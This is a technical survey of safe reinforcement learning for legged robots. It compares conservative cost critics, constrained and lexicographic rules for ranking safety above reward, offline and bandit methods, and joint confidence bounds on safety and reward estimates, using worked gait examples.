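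According to CAL, the disagreement shrinks during training because the quadratic penalty keeps the policy close to one local optimum, so new data concentrate there and the critics converge. In the example, once the spread falls below 0.8, the bound drops under 5 and the fast gait becomes available. The measurements are consistent with this explanation. On both example tasks, the ensemble's spread fell towards zero during training, and the bound came down towards the measured cost.

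This reply is convincing for gaits that resemble the current one. Data from other gaits helps little with a much better gait that looks quite different, and nothing in CAL makes the robot look for one. Li, Kooij and Spaan identify this as the main gap in earlier work on off-policy safe reinforcement learning, which lacked a principled way to explore within a cost limit while keeping the value estimates conservative.

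Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, raise a related complaint about conservative safety critics, a design from 2021 that biases cost estimates upwards during learning. Such a bias can flatten the differences between actions. If everything looks dangerous, the actor receives no clear signal about which way safety lies. Their Uncertain Safety Critic concentrates the conservatism where the critic is uncertain and the predicted cost is high. It first computes a score $u$ for each stored action, which measures how strongly a small change to that sample would alter the critic. The weight on the conservative term is then

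$$\tilde u = \log(1 + u) \times \begin{cases} 2 & \text{if the predicted cost is above the batch average,} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A further step selects the most uncertain actions and moves the critic's estimates for them towards its estimates for similar actions with low uncertainty. This makes the estimates more precise in little-explored regions, but it may hide a dangerous action that lies between two safe ones.

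On a navigation task with known hazards, the new method learned the slope of the cost much more accurately than the older design, with a mean squared error of 0.10 against 1.95. Better slopes should help the actor, and the results mostly support this. Compared with the conservative critic, the new method had lower mean cost on five of six tasks and higher reward on four. On CarButton2, reward rose from 6.45 to 7.69 and cost fell from 6.49 to 6.32. Several of these differences are small compared with the variation that Bethell and colleagues report, and on CarButton1 the conservative critic had the lower cost, 5.57 against 6.01. Their headline reduction in violations of about 40% matches the comparison on CarButton1 with an agent that had no safety constraint. If the value listed beside each task is its cost limit, as it appears to be, the new method's mean cost exceeded it on four of the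 six.

CAL's margin already varies with uncertainty because it is a multiple of the critics' disagreement. Bethell and colleagues' criticism therefore applies fully to critics that inflate cost everywhere, but much less to a bound of the form $\mu + k\sigma$, such as CAL's. Their method adds extra weight on actions that look costly. They did not compare it with CAL, and whether the extra weight would improve CAL is untested.

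## Ways to rank safety above performance

Besides cautious estimates, a robot needs a rule for choosing between a safer action and one with a higher reward. The common rules behave very differently, which is easiest to see when the values are certain. Suppose the robot can choose among four gaits whose expected cost and reward are known exactly, and the cost limit is 5.

| Gait | Expected cost $Q_c$ | Expected reward $Q_r$ | $Q_r - 2Q_c$ | Within the limit of 5? |
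|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle | 1.0 | 10 | 8.0 | yes |
| Walk | 1.1 | 40 | 37.8 | yes |
| Jog | 4.5 | 50 | 41.0 | yes |
| Sprint | 20.0 | 90 | 50.0 | no |

### Three rules and four gaits

A weighted sum ranks gaits by $Q_r - wQ_c$, where the weight $w$ is the amount of reward that offsets one unit of cost. At $w = 2$, the sprint ranks first. At $w = 5$, the walk ranks first with a score of 34.5, and the sprint drops to −10. If the sprint earned a reward of 140 instead of 90, it would score 40 and rank first again. Whatever the weight, a large enough reward outweighs any amount of danger.

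The weight is also hard to set. The jog has the highest score only if $w$ is between about 2.58 and 2.94. If its reward were 48 instead of 50, no weight would select it, even though it would still be the fastest gait within the limit. A penalty that grows faster than the cost works better. With $Q_r - Q_c^2$, the walk scores highest, and the sprint would need a reward of about 439 to beat it. A large enough reward can still outweigh the danger under this rule, but the reward needed rises steeply as the cost increases.

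A constraint picks the gait with the highest reward among those whose cost is at most $d$. With $d = 5$ that is the jog, and the sprint is excluded however high its reward. Cost has no influence below the limit, so the jog would still be chosen if it earned 40.1 instead of 50, even though its cost is four times the walk's. In safe reinforcement learning the limit usually applies to the average cost, so a policy can sometimes exceed it. A policy that sprints 3.2% of the time and jogs otherwise has a mean cost of 5 and a mean reward of 51.3, which beats jogging all the time. Training normally enforces the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier, which is a weight in a weighted sum of reward and cost that is adjusted until the limit holds.

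A strict lexicographic order compares costs first and uses reward only to break ties. It picks the shuffle, giving up 30 units of reward to reduce cost by 0.1. On this table, a weighted sum makes the same choice once $w$ exceeds 300. At such weights, an error of 0.1 in a cost estimate outweighs 30 units of reward, so the rule depends heavily on accurate safety estimates.

Most people would probably choose the walk, but none of the three rules does at these settings. "Safety-first" can also describe how an algorithm estimates values, rather than how it chooses actions. In COP-Q, Li and colleagues put safety first when estimating the two values, while the policy maximises a plain sum under hard safety and follows a constraint under soft safety.

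### Learning objectives in sequence

A small tolerance makes the lexicographic order usable. If the robot treats costs within 0.2 of the lowest as equal, the shuffle and the walk both remain candidates, and the robot chooses the walk for its higher reward. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) built a family of learning algorithms on this idea in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*.

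Their value-based algorithms learn a separate Q-value for each objective, numbered by priority. Safety comes first as a quantity to maximise, so here $Q_1 = -Q_c$. To choose an action, the agent starts with all actions, $\Delta_0 = A$, and filters them one objective at a time:

$$\Delta_i = \left\{a \in \Delta_{i-1} : Q_i(s,a) \ge \max_{a' \in \Delta_{i-1}} Q_i(s,a') - \tau\right\}.$$

It then picks at random among the actions that survive every filter. During training it sometimes takes a random action instead, to keep exploring.

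The filter also enters the learning target. In the version based on Q-learning, the target for objective $i$ is

$$y_i = r_i + \gamma_i \max_{a' \in \Delta_{i-1}(s')} Q_i(s',a'),$$

so the maximum covers only actions that the higher-priority objectives allow. With an ordinary maximum, the reward critic would value each state as if the robot could sprint from there, although the safety filter would never let it.

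Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023), in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, extend lexicographic learning to continuous actions and show that an agent can get stuck when its reward critic is trained without the filter. In one test, an agent had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle shaped like an upside-down U. They trained one critic to avoid the obstacle and another to reach the goal, then combined the two with a filter. The agent never collided, but it sometimes got stuck inside the U because the second critic had learned values for routes through the wall. After they used stored data to retrain that critic on only the permitted actions, the agent drove out and around. Compared with five other approaches, theirs was the only one that kept collisions at zero while learning to reach the goal, but it earned less reward than some of the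 others, which took shortcuts through the obstacle.

#### What the tolerance does to the guarantee

Skalse and colleagues prove that their value-based algorithms converge to a lexicographically optimal policy. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often. It also assumes that the tolerance is positive but smaller than the smallest difference between the true values of any two actions:

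$$0 < \tau < \min_{i,\,s,\,a \ne a'} \left|q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a')\right|.$$

Taken literally, this condition rules out exact ties, because a tie would make the smallest difference zero. Without ties, the safety objective alone would determine every choice, so the condition presumably refers only to actions that are not tied. Skalse and colleagues call it quite strong, because nobody can generally know the smallest difference in advance.

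It also conflicts with the reason for wanting a tolerance. The smallest difference in cost in the table is 0.1, so the theorem covers only tolerances below 0.1, all of which lead to the shuffle. It doesn't cover the tolerance of 0.2 that selects the walk. Tolerances small enough for the theorem help the agent recognise true ties despite small estimation errors, while choosing a larger one means judging how much safety is worth giving up.

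For larger tolerances a weaker result holds. In the limit, the policy's value on the top objective falls short of the best possible by at most

$$\frac{\tau}{1-\gamma},$$

and the same bound applies to the second objective. The policy may give up $\tau$ again at every step, so the losses add up. With $\tau = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is 20, four times the cost limit in the table. A tolerance that looks negligible for one action may not be negligible for an episode. Where the scale of the values is unknown, Skalse and colleagues suggest setting the tolerance as a fraction of the best value, and possibly shrinking it over time.

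#### The version for policy networks

Their second family of algorithms adjusts a policy network directly. It first improves the policy on objective 1, then improves it on objective 2 while holding objective 1 near the level already reached:

$$\max_{\theta} K_2(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad K_1(\theta) \ge k_1 - \tau.$$

Here $K_1$ and $K_2$ measure how well the policy does on each objective, and $k_1$ is the level reached on objective 1. The algorithm solves this with Lagrange multipliers and runs both stages at once, using smaller learning rates for lower-priority objectives. It resembles a constrained method, except that the agent finds the limit by learning how safe it can be, which is useful when nobody knows what level of safety is achievable. The algorithm has the same convergence guarantee as the single-objective method it builds on, which for neural networks often means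 only a local optimum. Neither family guarantees safety during training.

#### The safety experiments

Skalse and colleagues tested one value-based algorithm, LDQN, and two policy-based ones, LA2C and LPPO, on three tasks, each with a reward and a safety cost. They ran each algorithm ten times per task and compared the algorithms with three constrained methods that solve slightly different problems: RCPO limits the expected cost, AproPO sets bounds on both reward and cost, and VaR_AC limits the probability of a high cost.

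In the first task, a cart must balance a pole without leaving a safe region. All the lexicographic algorithms learned fairly safe policies. LDQN earned the most reward of the safe algorithms, about as much as agents with no safety objective. LA2C and LPPO stayed in the safe region more but earned less reward.

The second task is a large grid with unsafe squares, where the agent slips in a random direction one time in ten. LDQN was the safest algorithm but earned no reward. Strictly ranking safety above reward would lead to this behavior, because every route to the goal carries more risk of slipping onto an unsafe square than staying away from the goal does. LA2C and LPPO were about as safe as RCPO and VaR_AC and earned the most reward.

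The third task is a road junction with dense traffic, with a reward of 10 for arriving and a cost of 1 for each collision. Every algorithm collided about as often as an agent acting at random, but learned to arrive more often. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, because the agent improves on the second objective when the first is too hard. That description is generous for a safety objective, since a car that collides as often as a random driver has not put safety first in any useful sense, even if it reaches its destination more often.

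### LexiSafe and learning from a fixed dataset

A robot that must not do anything unsafe even during training can learn offline, from a fixed dataset. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies a lexicographic order in this setting. The first stage minimises expected cost, and the second maximises reward among policies whose expected cost is at most a limit $\kappa$. Both stages keep the policy close to the behaviour in the dataset, because the critics have no data on actions outside it.

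In both stages the policy learns by imitating the dataset selectively. The cost advantage $A^c(s,a) = Q_c(s,a) - V_c(s)$ measures how much more an action costs than is typical in that state. In stage one, each recorded action counts with weight

$$\exp\left(-\beta_c A^c(s,a)\right).$$

At $\beta_c = 1$, an action that costs 1 less than usual has a weight of 2.72, and one that costs 1 more has a weight of 0.37. The network that estimates $V_c$ uses a lopsided loss, meant to keep it from underestimating cost. Stage two continues with the same policy network and changes the weight to

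$$\exp\left(\beta_r A^r(s,a) - \lambda A^c(s,a)\right),$$

where $A^r$ is the matching advantage in reward and $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier. The cost term is there so that the network does not forget what it learned in stage one. The stages can run one after the other or alternate within each round of training.

The second stage allows any cost up to $\kappa$, even if stage one achieved a lower cost, so it is not strictly lexicographic. In the table above, it could start from the shuffle and end at the jog. LexiSafe is closer to a constrained method that starts from a safe policy.

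#### What the bounds cover

The safety bound holds with probability at least $1 - \varrho$:

$$J_c(\pi_{\text{safe}}) \le \kappa + \mathcal{O}\left(c_m T^2 \sqrt{\frac{\mathcal{C}\,\bigl(p L \log p + \log(1/\varrho)\bigr)}{|\mathcal{D}|}}\right).$$

$J_c$ is the expected cumulative cost, $c_m$ the largest cost of a single step, $p$ the number of network parameters and $L$ the number of layers. $T = 1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that count. $|\mathcal{D}|$ is the size of the dataset, and $\mathcal{C}$ measures how poorly the data cover the situations the new policy visits. Four times as much data halves the possible excess over the limit. Yang and colleagues used a discount of 0.995, which makes the factor $T^2$ equal to 40,000, so the bound is probably far too loose to certify a real controller. They acknowledge that such bounds may be loose for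 deep networks, and that $\mathcal{C}$ is hard to estimate in practice.

More importantly, $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ is the policy at the end of stage one, but the robot would use the policy from stage two. Yang and colleagues bound only the reward shortfall of the stage-two policy. They assume that it stays as safe as it was at the start, and they expect this to hold in practice. Their estimate of the data needed to learn a safe and optimal policy combines the two results, so it also depends on the cost of the stage-one policy.

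#### Results within the limit

Yang and colleagues compared LexiSafe with five earlier methods on 12 simulated robot tasks, with 250 test runs per task. They divided each cost by its limit, so a value below 1 counts as safe, and scaled reward so that higher is better. LexiSafe and two of the earlier methods, FISOR and LSPC-O, each had an average cost below 1 on all 12 tasks. The table gives averages over each group of tasks.

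| Method | Reward, Safety Gym (5 tasks) | Cost | Reward, Bullet Safety Gym (7 tasks) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| LSPC-O | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| LexiSafe | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

LexiSafe earned the most reward of the three and had the highest cost. In Safety Gym, its reward was 0.02 higher than LSPC-O's, and its cost was more than four times as high. Yang and colleagues treat any cost below 1 as equally acceptable, which is reasonable for a constraint, but a lexicographic order would rank FISOR or LSPC-O above LexiSafe because their costs are lower. The costs are also averages, and the swimming robot's average of 0.92 is close enough to the limit of 1 that some individual runs may have exceeded it.

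Yang and colleagues trained a version for several costs to drive in simulation, with crashes and speeding as separate costs. They ranked crashes first in one run and speeding first in another. Both times it brought the top-ranked cost under its limit before addressing the other, and it raised reward last. For comparison, they trained an agent on a single weighted sum, with a weight of 1 on speeding and weights from 10 to 5,000 on crashes. None of these weights gave a satisfactory policy, and larger weights did not reliably reduce crashes.

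This is some evidence against fixed weights. But a weight of 5,000 already penalized crashes heavily, so the problem was probably the difficulty of learning from numbers of such different sizes. LexiSafe also adjusts its multipliers during training, which the weighted agent could not do. A weighted sum with adjustable weights would have been a fairer comparison.

### When the values are estimates

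A lexicographic order uses the second objective only to break ties on the first, and noisy estimates are never exactly tied. If two gaits are equally safe, a strict order picks the one whose cost estimate happens to be lower and ignores reward. Counting estimates within a fixed tolerance as tied helps only when the tolerance suits the noise. If the two estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, a tolerance of 0.2 counts them as tied 84% of the time, but this falls to 11% when the standard deviation is 1.

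A better approach compares confidence intervals and treats two actions as tied when their intervals overlap. Suppose the costs of the shuffle and the walk are estimated at $1.0 \pm 0.3$ and $1.1 \pm 0.3$. The intervals overlap, so the robot chooses the action with the higher reward and walks. After more training, the estimates are $1.0 \pm 0.02$ and $1.1 \pm 0.02$. The intervals no longer overlap, so the robot switches to the slower but safer shuffle. Intervals solve the problem of noise, but as the data accumulate, the rule turns back into the strict order, which gives up any amount of reward for a trivial gain in safety. Avoiding this requires a tolerance that remains however much data the robot collects.

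Overlapping intervals are also a poor test of safety. An untried leap with an estimated cost of $3 \pm 2.5$ passes the filter because its interval overlaps with the shuffle's. The agent then chooses the leap if it has the highest predicted reward, even though its cost could be 5.5, which is above the limit. The agent needs separate tests for whether two actions are tied and whether an action is safe enough.

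#### Lexicographic bandits

*Safe Multi-Objective Linear Bandits with Hierarchical Preferences* (Xue, He and colleagues, 2026) uses both tests. In a bandit problem, the agent makes a series of choices, and no choice affects the situation at the next one, so the agent does not need to predict future states. Here a list of features $x$ describes each option, and the option's expected value on each objective is a weighted sum of those features with unknown weights. The agent estimates the weights from past outcomes. Its uncertainty about an option is small if it has often chosen similar ones.

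The agent goes through the objectives in order of priority and removes options that fall behind the best by more than a multiple of the current confidence width. This margin keeps it from removing an option before it has enough data to distinguish that option from the best. If the agent is still too unsure about one of the remaining options, it tries that option to learn more about it. Otherwise, it halves the width and filters again.

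The separate safety test compares an option with a known baseline choice, using a lower confidence bound. In the stage-wise version, the worst plausible value of an option must satisfy

$$\min_{\theta \in \mathcal{C}^i} \langle \theta, x \rangle \ge (1-\alpha)\,\mu^i(x^b)$$

for every objective $i$, where $\mathcal{C}^i$ is the set of plausible weights, $x^b$ the baseline and $\alpha$ the permitted loss. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and a baseline worth 1, an option must be worth at least 0.9 even in the worst case.

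The cumulative version applies the test to the total over all rounds. If the agent's worst-case total after 100 rounds is 95, it needs only 90.9 after the next round, so it may take an option that could be worth nothing. This suits a shop that can offset a bad day with good ones, but it suits a walking robot much less, because a hundred safe steps do not make the next fall any less harmful.

Xue and colleagues prove bounds on regret, the accumulated gap between the agent's choices and the best ones. For the top objective, adding more objectives barely changes the bound's main term. For the second, that term grows by a factor of $1 + w$, where $w$ is the most a lower objective can gain per unit lost on a higher one. In the table of gaits, moving from the shuffle to the walk gains 30 units of reward for 0.1 units of cost, so $w$ is 300 in those units. The guarantee on reward is weakest where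 a small loss of safety would bring a large reward, which is also where a strict order is hardest to defend.

In the experiments, the lexicographic agents did about as well on the top objective as agents that optimised only that objective, and better on the lower ones. One test was an artificial problem in which many options tied exactly on the top objective, the most favourable case for a lexicographic order. In the other, agents recommended films using 100,000 ratings, with user satisfaction ranked above diversity and genre. Neither test involved physical danger or choices with delayed effects, and Xue and colleagues leave to future work the case where values are not linear in the features.

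### When no action meets the limit

A conservative bound can rule out every action, for instance on unfamiliar ground where the critics' estimates differ widely for all of them. Suppose a robot steps onto ice and has three options, with a cost limit of 5. The upper bound is again the mean plus $\beta$ times the spread, with $\beta = 1$.

| Action | Mean cost | Spread | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
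| Keep walking | 4.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Turn back | 5.0 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Stop | 3.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

All three bounds exceed 5, so the constraint rules out every action and can't be used to choose one. If no policy satisfies the constraint during training, the Lagrange multiplier keeps rising until reward has almost no effect, and the agent ends up minimising its estimated cost.

Stopping is the natural response for many systems. For example, a program that bids for advertising can stop bidding. But a robot in mid-stride risks falling if it stops, which is why stopping has the widest spread in the table. Stopping also produces no data on the other actions, so their bounds don't change and the robot may never move again.

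A known safe fallback avoids some of these problems. When an option fails the cumulative test of Xue and colleagues, their algorithm plays the baseline and does not update its estimates. Their stage-wise algorithm falls back when no option passes or when its estimates are still too rough. It then mixes the baseline with a random change so that the agent keeps learning. The change must be small enough to stay within the permitted loss. If the baseline is worth 0.5, the unknown weights have a length of at most 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the random part can make up at most 3.3% of the choice.

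However, the fallback must be known to be safe in the current situation. Xue and colleagues assume a baseline of known value in every round. A gait that engineers have tested only on dry floors does not meet that assumption on ice. Sometimes a proof can rule out infeasibility. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a theoretical paper on zero constraint violation, proves that its planning step has a feasible solution at every iteration, provided its confidence bounds hold.

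If there is no trustworthy fallback, the robot can take the action with the lowest upper bound. On the ice, that action is turning back, which has the highest mean cost but the least uncertainty. This emergency choice depends on $\beta$, which engineers usually tune for good average performance. At $\beta = 0.6$, the bounds are 5.2 for walking on, 5.3 for turning back and 5.4 for stopping. All three still exceed the limit, but the robot now walks on.

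A lexicographic order has no safety limit, so it always selects the least bad action. This makes it robust, but it gives no signal when even that action is unsafe. In the traffic experiment of Skalse and colleagues, the agents kept driving even though they collided as often as a random driver. Keeping a limit alongside the order would at least let the system alert an operator when no action meets it. In that case, it seems reasonable for the system to use a fallback verified for the present conditions or, if there is none, to choose the action with the lowest upper bound on cost and raise an alarm. The system should treat stopping as another action with its own estimated cost, unless stopping is known to be harmless.

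### Why keep safety and reward separate

Everything so far assumes that an agent should have more than one objective. The AI safety case for this starts from the difficulty of writing a single reward function that covers everything people care about. The designer must decide in advance how heavily to penalise every kind of harm, and an agent that maximises the reward will find the harms that are penalised too lightly. Skalse and colleagues give the example of Asimov's laws of robotics, where some duties rank absolutely above others. They argue that there is generally no straightforward way to turn such laws into one number without sometimes rewarding the agent for putting a lesser duty first.

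Separate objectives also make an agent easier to inspect. If it chose a sprint, an engineer can check whether it underestimated the danger or recognized the danger but gave more weight to the reward. Rietz and colleagues plot the set of actions that the safety objective permits in a given state, which lets a person predict what the agent will avoid. A person could also change a running system's priorities without writing a new reward function, but the agent may perform poorly afterward because a critic's estimates hold for the policy it was trained on. The agent stuck inside the U-shaped obstacle had been given a new priority without retraining.

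One objection to keeping the objectives separate is that the difference is only one of form, since any rule for combining objectives could be written as a single objective. Rietz and colleagues do this for the lexicographic order, with a combined value that equals the reward value for permitted actions and minus infinity for forbidden ones. The separation therefore adds nothing to what an agent could be told to do. But the agent still has to learn a separate safety value to know which actions to forbid, so the engineer can inspect and adjust the parts.

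The harder objection is that someone still has to choose the order and the limits. In the table of gaits, a tolerance of 0.05 leads to the shuffle, 0.2 to the walk and 4 to the jog. The engineer still trades speed against safety, but does so by choosing a tolerance instead of a weight. Rietz and colleagues set their thresholds by hand and list this as a limitation, since suitable values depend on the task and users' preferences. In the driving experiment of Yang and colleagues, training worked equally well whether crashes were ranked above or below speeding, so it could not show which order was right. When several people bear the risk, such as a passenger in a hurry and a pedestrian, they may want different orders, and no learning algorithm can settle that disagreement.

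One advantage of limits over weights is that a regulator or a hospital can discuss whether a robot may fall once in a thousand hours, and can check afterwards whether it stayed within that limit. Few people outside the laboratory could say whether a unit of cost should be worth 2.5 or 3 units of reward, although in the table of gaits 2.5 selects the sprint and 3 selects the walk.

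## Bounding safety and reward together

An agent that estimates safety and reward separately has two uncertain estimates for every action, and their errors are often related. Bounding each estimate on its own ignores that relation. According to Li and colleagues, this can make the estimates too pessimistic, so the agent needs more data to learn. They designed COP-Q to use the relation between the errors while staying cautious about safety.

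Suppose four critics each estimate the safety and the reward of the same stride. Safety here means the survival reward, so higher is better for both.

| Critic | Safety | Reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 20.8 | 32.8 |
| B | 12 | 14.4 | 26.4 |
| C | 8 | 25.6 | 33.6 |
| D | 8 | 19.2 | 27.2 |
| Mean | 10 | 20 | 30 |

The standard deviations are 2 for safety and 4 for reward. The covariance is the average product of the deviations from the two means:

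$$\frac{(2)(0.8) + (2)(-5.6) + (-2)(5.6) + (-2)(-0.8)}{4} = -4.8.$$

Dividing it by $2 \times 4$ gives the correlation, $\rho = -0.6$. Critics that rate the stride as safer tend to give it a lower reward. With safety written first, the mean vector and the covariance matrix are

$$\mu = \begin{pmatrix} 10 \\ 20 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} \sigma_c^2 & \rho\sigma_c\sigma_r \\ \rho\sigma_c\sigma_r & \sigma_r^2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & -4.8 \\ -4.8 & 16 \end{pmatrix}.$$

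All the bounds below use these numbers, with $\beta = 1$ and equal weights on the two objectives.

### Why the two estimates err together

The safety and reward estimates come from the same stored experience, and their learning targets use the same next action. If the replay buffer contains few strides like this one, the critics have to extrapolate both safety and reward, so both spreads are wide.

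Sharing parts of a network can also link the reward and safety estimates. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) describes a controller whose reward critic and safety critic share an encoder, a network that turns the state into a shorter list of features. Training must find features that help predict both values. If the encoder gives two different situations nearly the same features, both critics will fail to distinguish them. A single critic with two outputs behaves similarly when the outputs share most of their layers.

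The sign of the correlation depends on the task. Basaklar, Gumussoy and Ogras (2022) introduce *PD-MORL*, which trains a single network for all weightings of the objectives, and observe that a robot moving slowly to save energy is also less likely to fall. So a critic that overestimates how fast a stride will carry the robot will probably also overestimate reward and underestimate survival, and errors of this kind make the correlation negative.

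Hard safety also pushes the correlation toward positive values. A fall ends the episode and cuts off both future reward and future survival, so a critic that predicts a fall too early will underestimate both. In the hard-safety tasks of Li and colleagues, the average correlation was still negative for all four robots, from −0.05 to −0.41, which suggests that the trade-off between speed and stability had a larger effect. The example's correlation of −0.6 is therefore stronger than any average they found, and it makes the differences between the bounds look larger than they usually are.

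### Separate bounds

The usual approach subtracts one standard deviation from each mean, which gives $(8, 16)$ for safety and reward. *VaDar* (2026) also treats each value separately. Each of its ten critics outputs one value per subgoal, and the algorithm combines the critics' values for each subgoal, for instance by taking the minimum. For the four critics above, the minimum gives $(8, 14.4)$. The safety value comes from critics C and D and the reward value from critic B, so no critic predicted this pair.

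To see how extreme a pair is, one has to measure its distance from the mean in the joint distribution. Let $z_c$ and $z_r$ be the deviations of safety and reward, each divided by its own standard deviation. The distance $D$, known as the Mahalanobis distance, satisfies

$$D^2 = (q-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(q-\mu) = \frac{z_c^2 - 2\rho z_c z_r + z_r^2}{1-\rho^2}.$$

For $(8, 16)$ both standardised deviations are −1, so

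$$D^2 = \frac{1 + 1.2 + 1}{0.64} = 5 \qquad\text{and}\qquad D \approx 2.24.$$

The same pair of margins would lie at a distance of 1.41 with no correlation and 1.12 with a correlation of +0.6. A margin of one standard deviation on each estimate is therefore much more pessimistic when the errors tend to have opposite signs. If the estimates are jointly normal, both fall at least one standard deviation below their means about 0.2% of the time at $\rho = -0.6$, compared with 2.5% when they are uncorrelated.

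The excess is easiest to see in the sum, which is what the actor maximises under hard safety. The separate bounds add up to 24, which is 6 below the mean of 30. But a low safety estimate usually comes with a high reward estimate, so the errors partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the sum is only

$$\sqrt{4 + 16 - 9.6} \approx 3.22.$$

The actor therefore treats the stride as if its total were almost two standard deviations below average. It would rank a stride with a guaranteed total of 25 higher.

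### The lowest weighted sum

A natural repair is to bound the sum itself. All pairs at the same distance $\beta$ from the mean form an ellipse, the confidence ellipse:

$$(q-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(q-\mu) = \beta^2.$$

With a negative correlation, the ellipse is tilted and is longest in the direction where one value is high and the other low. The pair $(8, 16)$ lies well outside the ellipse for $\beta = 1$. The repair replaces this pair with the point on the ellipse that has the lowest weighted sum $w^{\top}q$.

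At that point the ellipse just touches a line of constant weighted sum. The direction perpendicular to the ellipse, $\Sigma^{-1}(q-\mu)$, must then be parallel to $w$, so $q - \mu$ is a negative multiple of $\Sigma w$. Choosing the multiple that puts the point at distance $\beta$ gives

$$q = \mu - \beta\,\frac{\Sigma w}{\sqrt{w^{\top}\Sigma w}}.$$

With $w = (1, 1)$, $\Sigma w$ is $(-0.8,\, 11.2)$ and $\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma w}$ is about 3.22, so the bound is about $(10.25,\, 16.53)$. Its components add up to 26.78, which is one standard deviation below the mean of the sum, as expected for $\beta = 1$.

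The safety value, however, is now above the critics' mean of 10. Reward has the wider spread, so the quickest way to a low total is a low reward, and with a negative correlation a low reward goes with high safety. The same thing happens whenever

$$w_c\sigma_c < -\rho\, w_r\sigma_r,$$

which here reads $2 < 2.4$. Measuring reward in units twice as large would halve its standard deviation to 2, and at the same weights the safety bound would drop to 9.11. Whether the bound is cautious about safety therefore depends on the units of reward.

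Weighted sums have this problem even without uncertainty. In an example from Basaklar and colleagues, efficiency is scored from 0 to 1 with a weight of 0.9, and a second objective is scored from 1 to 10 with a weight of 0.1. An action that scores 0.9 on efficiency and 1 on the second objective has a weighted sum of 0.91. An action that scores 0.1 and 10 has a higher sum, 1.09, although the weights were supposed to favour efficiency.

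A simpler version needs no ellipse and takes both values from the critic with the lowest sum. Of the four critics in the table, this is critic B, with estimates of 12 and 14.4, but no critic has a higher safety value.

Near danger, overestimating survival should do the same harm as underestimating cost, which Gao and colleagues warn about. The overestimate also accumulates when it is part of a learning target. If the bound added 0.25 to safety at every step, the safety estimate would end up about 25 too high at $\gamma = 0.99$.

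### From the ellipse to a general bound

COP-Q also picks a point on the ellipse, but derives it differently. The derivation starts by assuming that the critics' pairs of estimates follow a joint normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. In support, the COP-Q paper cites *Gaussian Approximation for Bias Reduction in Q-Learning* (D'Eramo, Cini and colleagues, 2021), which addresses the upward bias caused by the maximum in Q-learning.

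*Learning Pessimism for Robust and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes the same assumption for a single value and justifies it with the central limit theorem, since many sources of randomness affect each critic's training. This is a reason to expect a roughly normal distribution but not a proof, because the theorem concerns sums of many small effects, and training a neural network doesn't simply add them up.

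For some simpler algorithms, the normalised error has been proven to approach a normal distribution as the number of samples $n$ grows. *On Gaussian approximation for entropy-regularized Q-learning with function approximation* (2026) covers critics that are linear in a fixed set of features. Its bound on the gap between the two distributions shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/4}$, so halving the bound takes about 16 times as many samples. *Sharp Gaussian Approximation for Q-Learning* (2026) cites a first result for Q-learning that updates only the state and action it has just visited. That bound shrinks as $n^{-1/6}$, so halving it takes 64 times as many samples, although the two results measure the gap differently. Neither result covers the spread of a few deep critics trained from one replay buffer.

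Computing the bound requires only a mean and a covariance. If the estimates are also normally distributed, about 39% of them lie inside the ellipse for two values at $\beta = 1$.

Under the assumption, a pair of estimates has the form

$$q = \mu + Rz, \qquad RR^{\top} = \Sigma,$$

where $z$ holds two independent standard normal numbers. The matrix $R$ is a square root of the covariance matrix: it turns unrelated noise into noise with the right spreads and the right correlation. For one value, the lower confidence bound sets $z = -\beta$. For two, the agent must divide the same distance $\beta$ between the components of $z$, and it does so in proportion to the weights. With $w$ scaled to length 1, so that equal weights become $(0.71, 0.71)$, this gives the general bound

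$$Q^{\text{low}} = \mu - \beta R w.$$

Since $(Rw)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(Rw) = w^{\top}w = 1$, the bound always lies on the ellipse at distance $\beta$.

### Many roots for one covariance

A covariance matrix has infinitely many square roots. If $O$ is any rotation, then $OO^{\top}$ is the identity matrix and

$$(RO)(RO)^{\top} = R\,OO^{\top}R^{\top} = RR^{\top} = \Sigma,$$

so $RO$ is a root as well. A rotation can also turn $w$ to any direction. Every point on the ellipse is therefore the general bound for some choice of root, including the point with the lowest weighted sum. The formula alone does not decide how cautious the agent is about safety. The choice of root does.

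The standard roots give very different bounds in the example:

| Root | Safety bound | Reward bound |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 9.31 | 17.83 |
| Principal components | 8.00 | 22.45 |
| Principal components, one sign flipped | 9.97 | 16.84 |
| Cholesky, safety first | 8.59 | 19.43 |
| Cholesky, reward first | 9.72 | 17.17 |

There is the same freedom in whitening, a statistical method that converts correlated variables into uncorrelated ones with variance 1, because a whitening matrix is the inverse of a root. *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation* (Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer, 2015) compares five natural choices of this matrix. The symmetric version keeps the new variables as close as possible to the originals. Principal components put as much of the variation as possible into the first few new variables.

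Principal components would be an odd choice for a safety bound because the weights would apply to the long and short axes of the ellipse, which mix safety and reward. The axes also have no natural sign. Kessy and colleagues note that different software often returns different signs, and in the table one flip moves the safety bound by almost 2. The symmetric root avoids the sign problem, but it treats safety and reward alike and lets uncertainty in reward reduce the safety margin.

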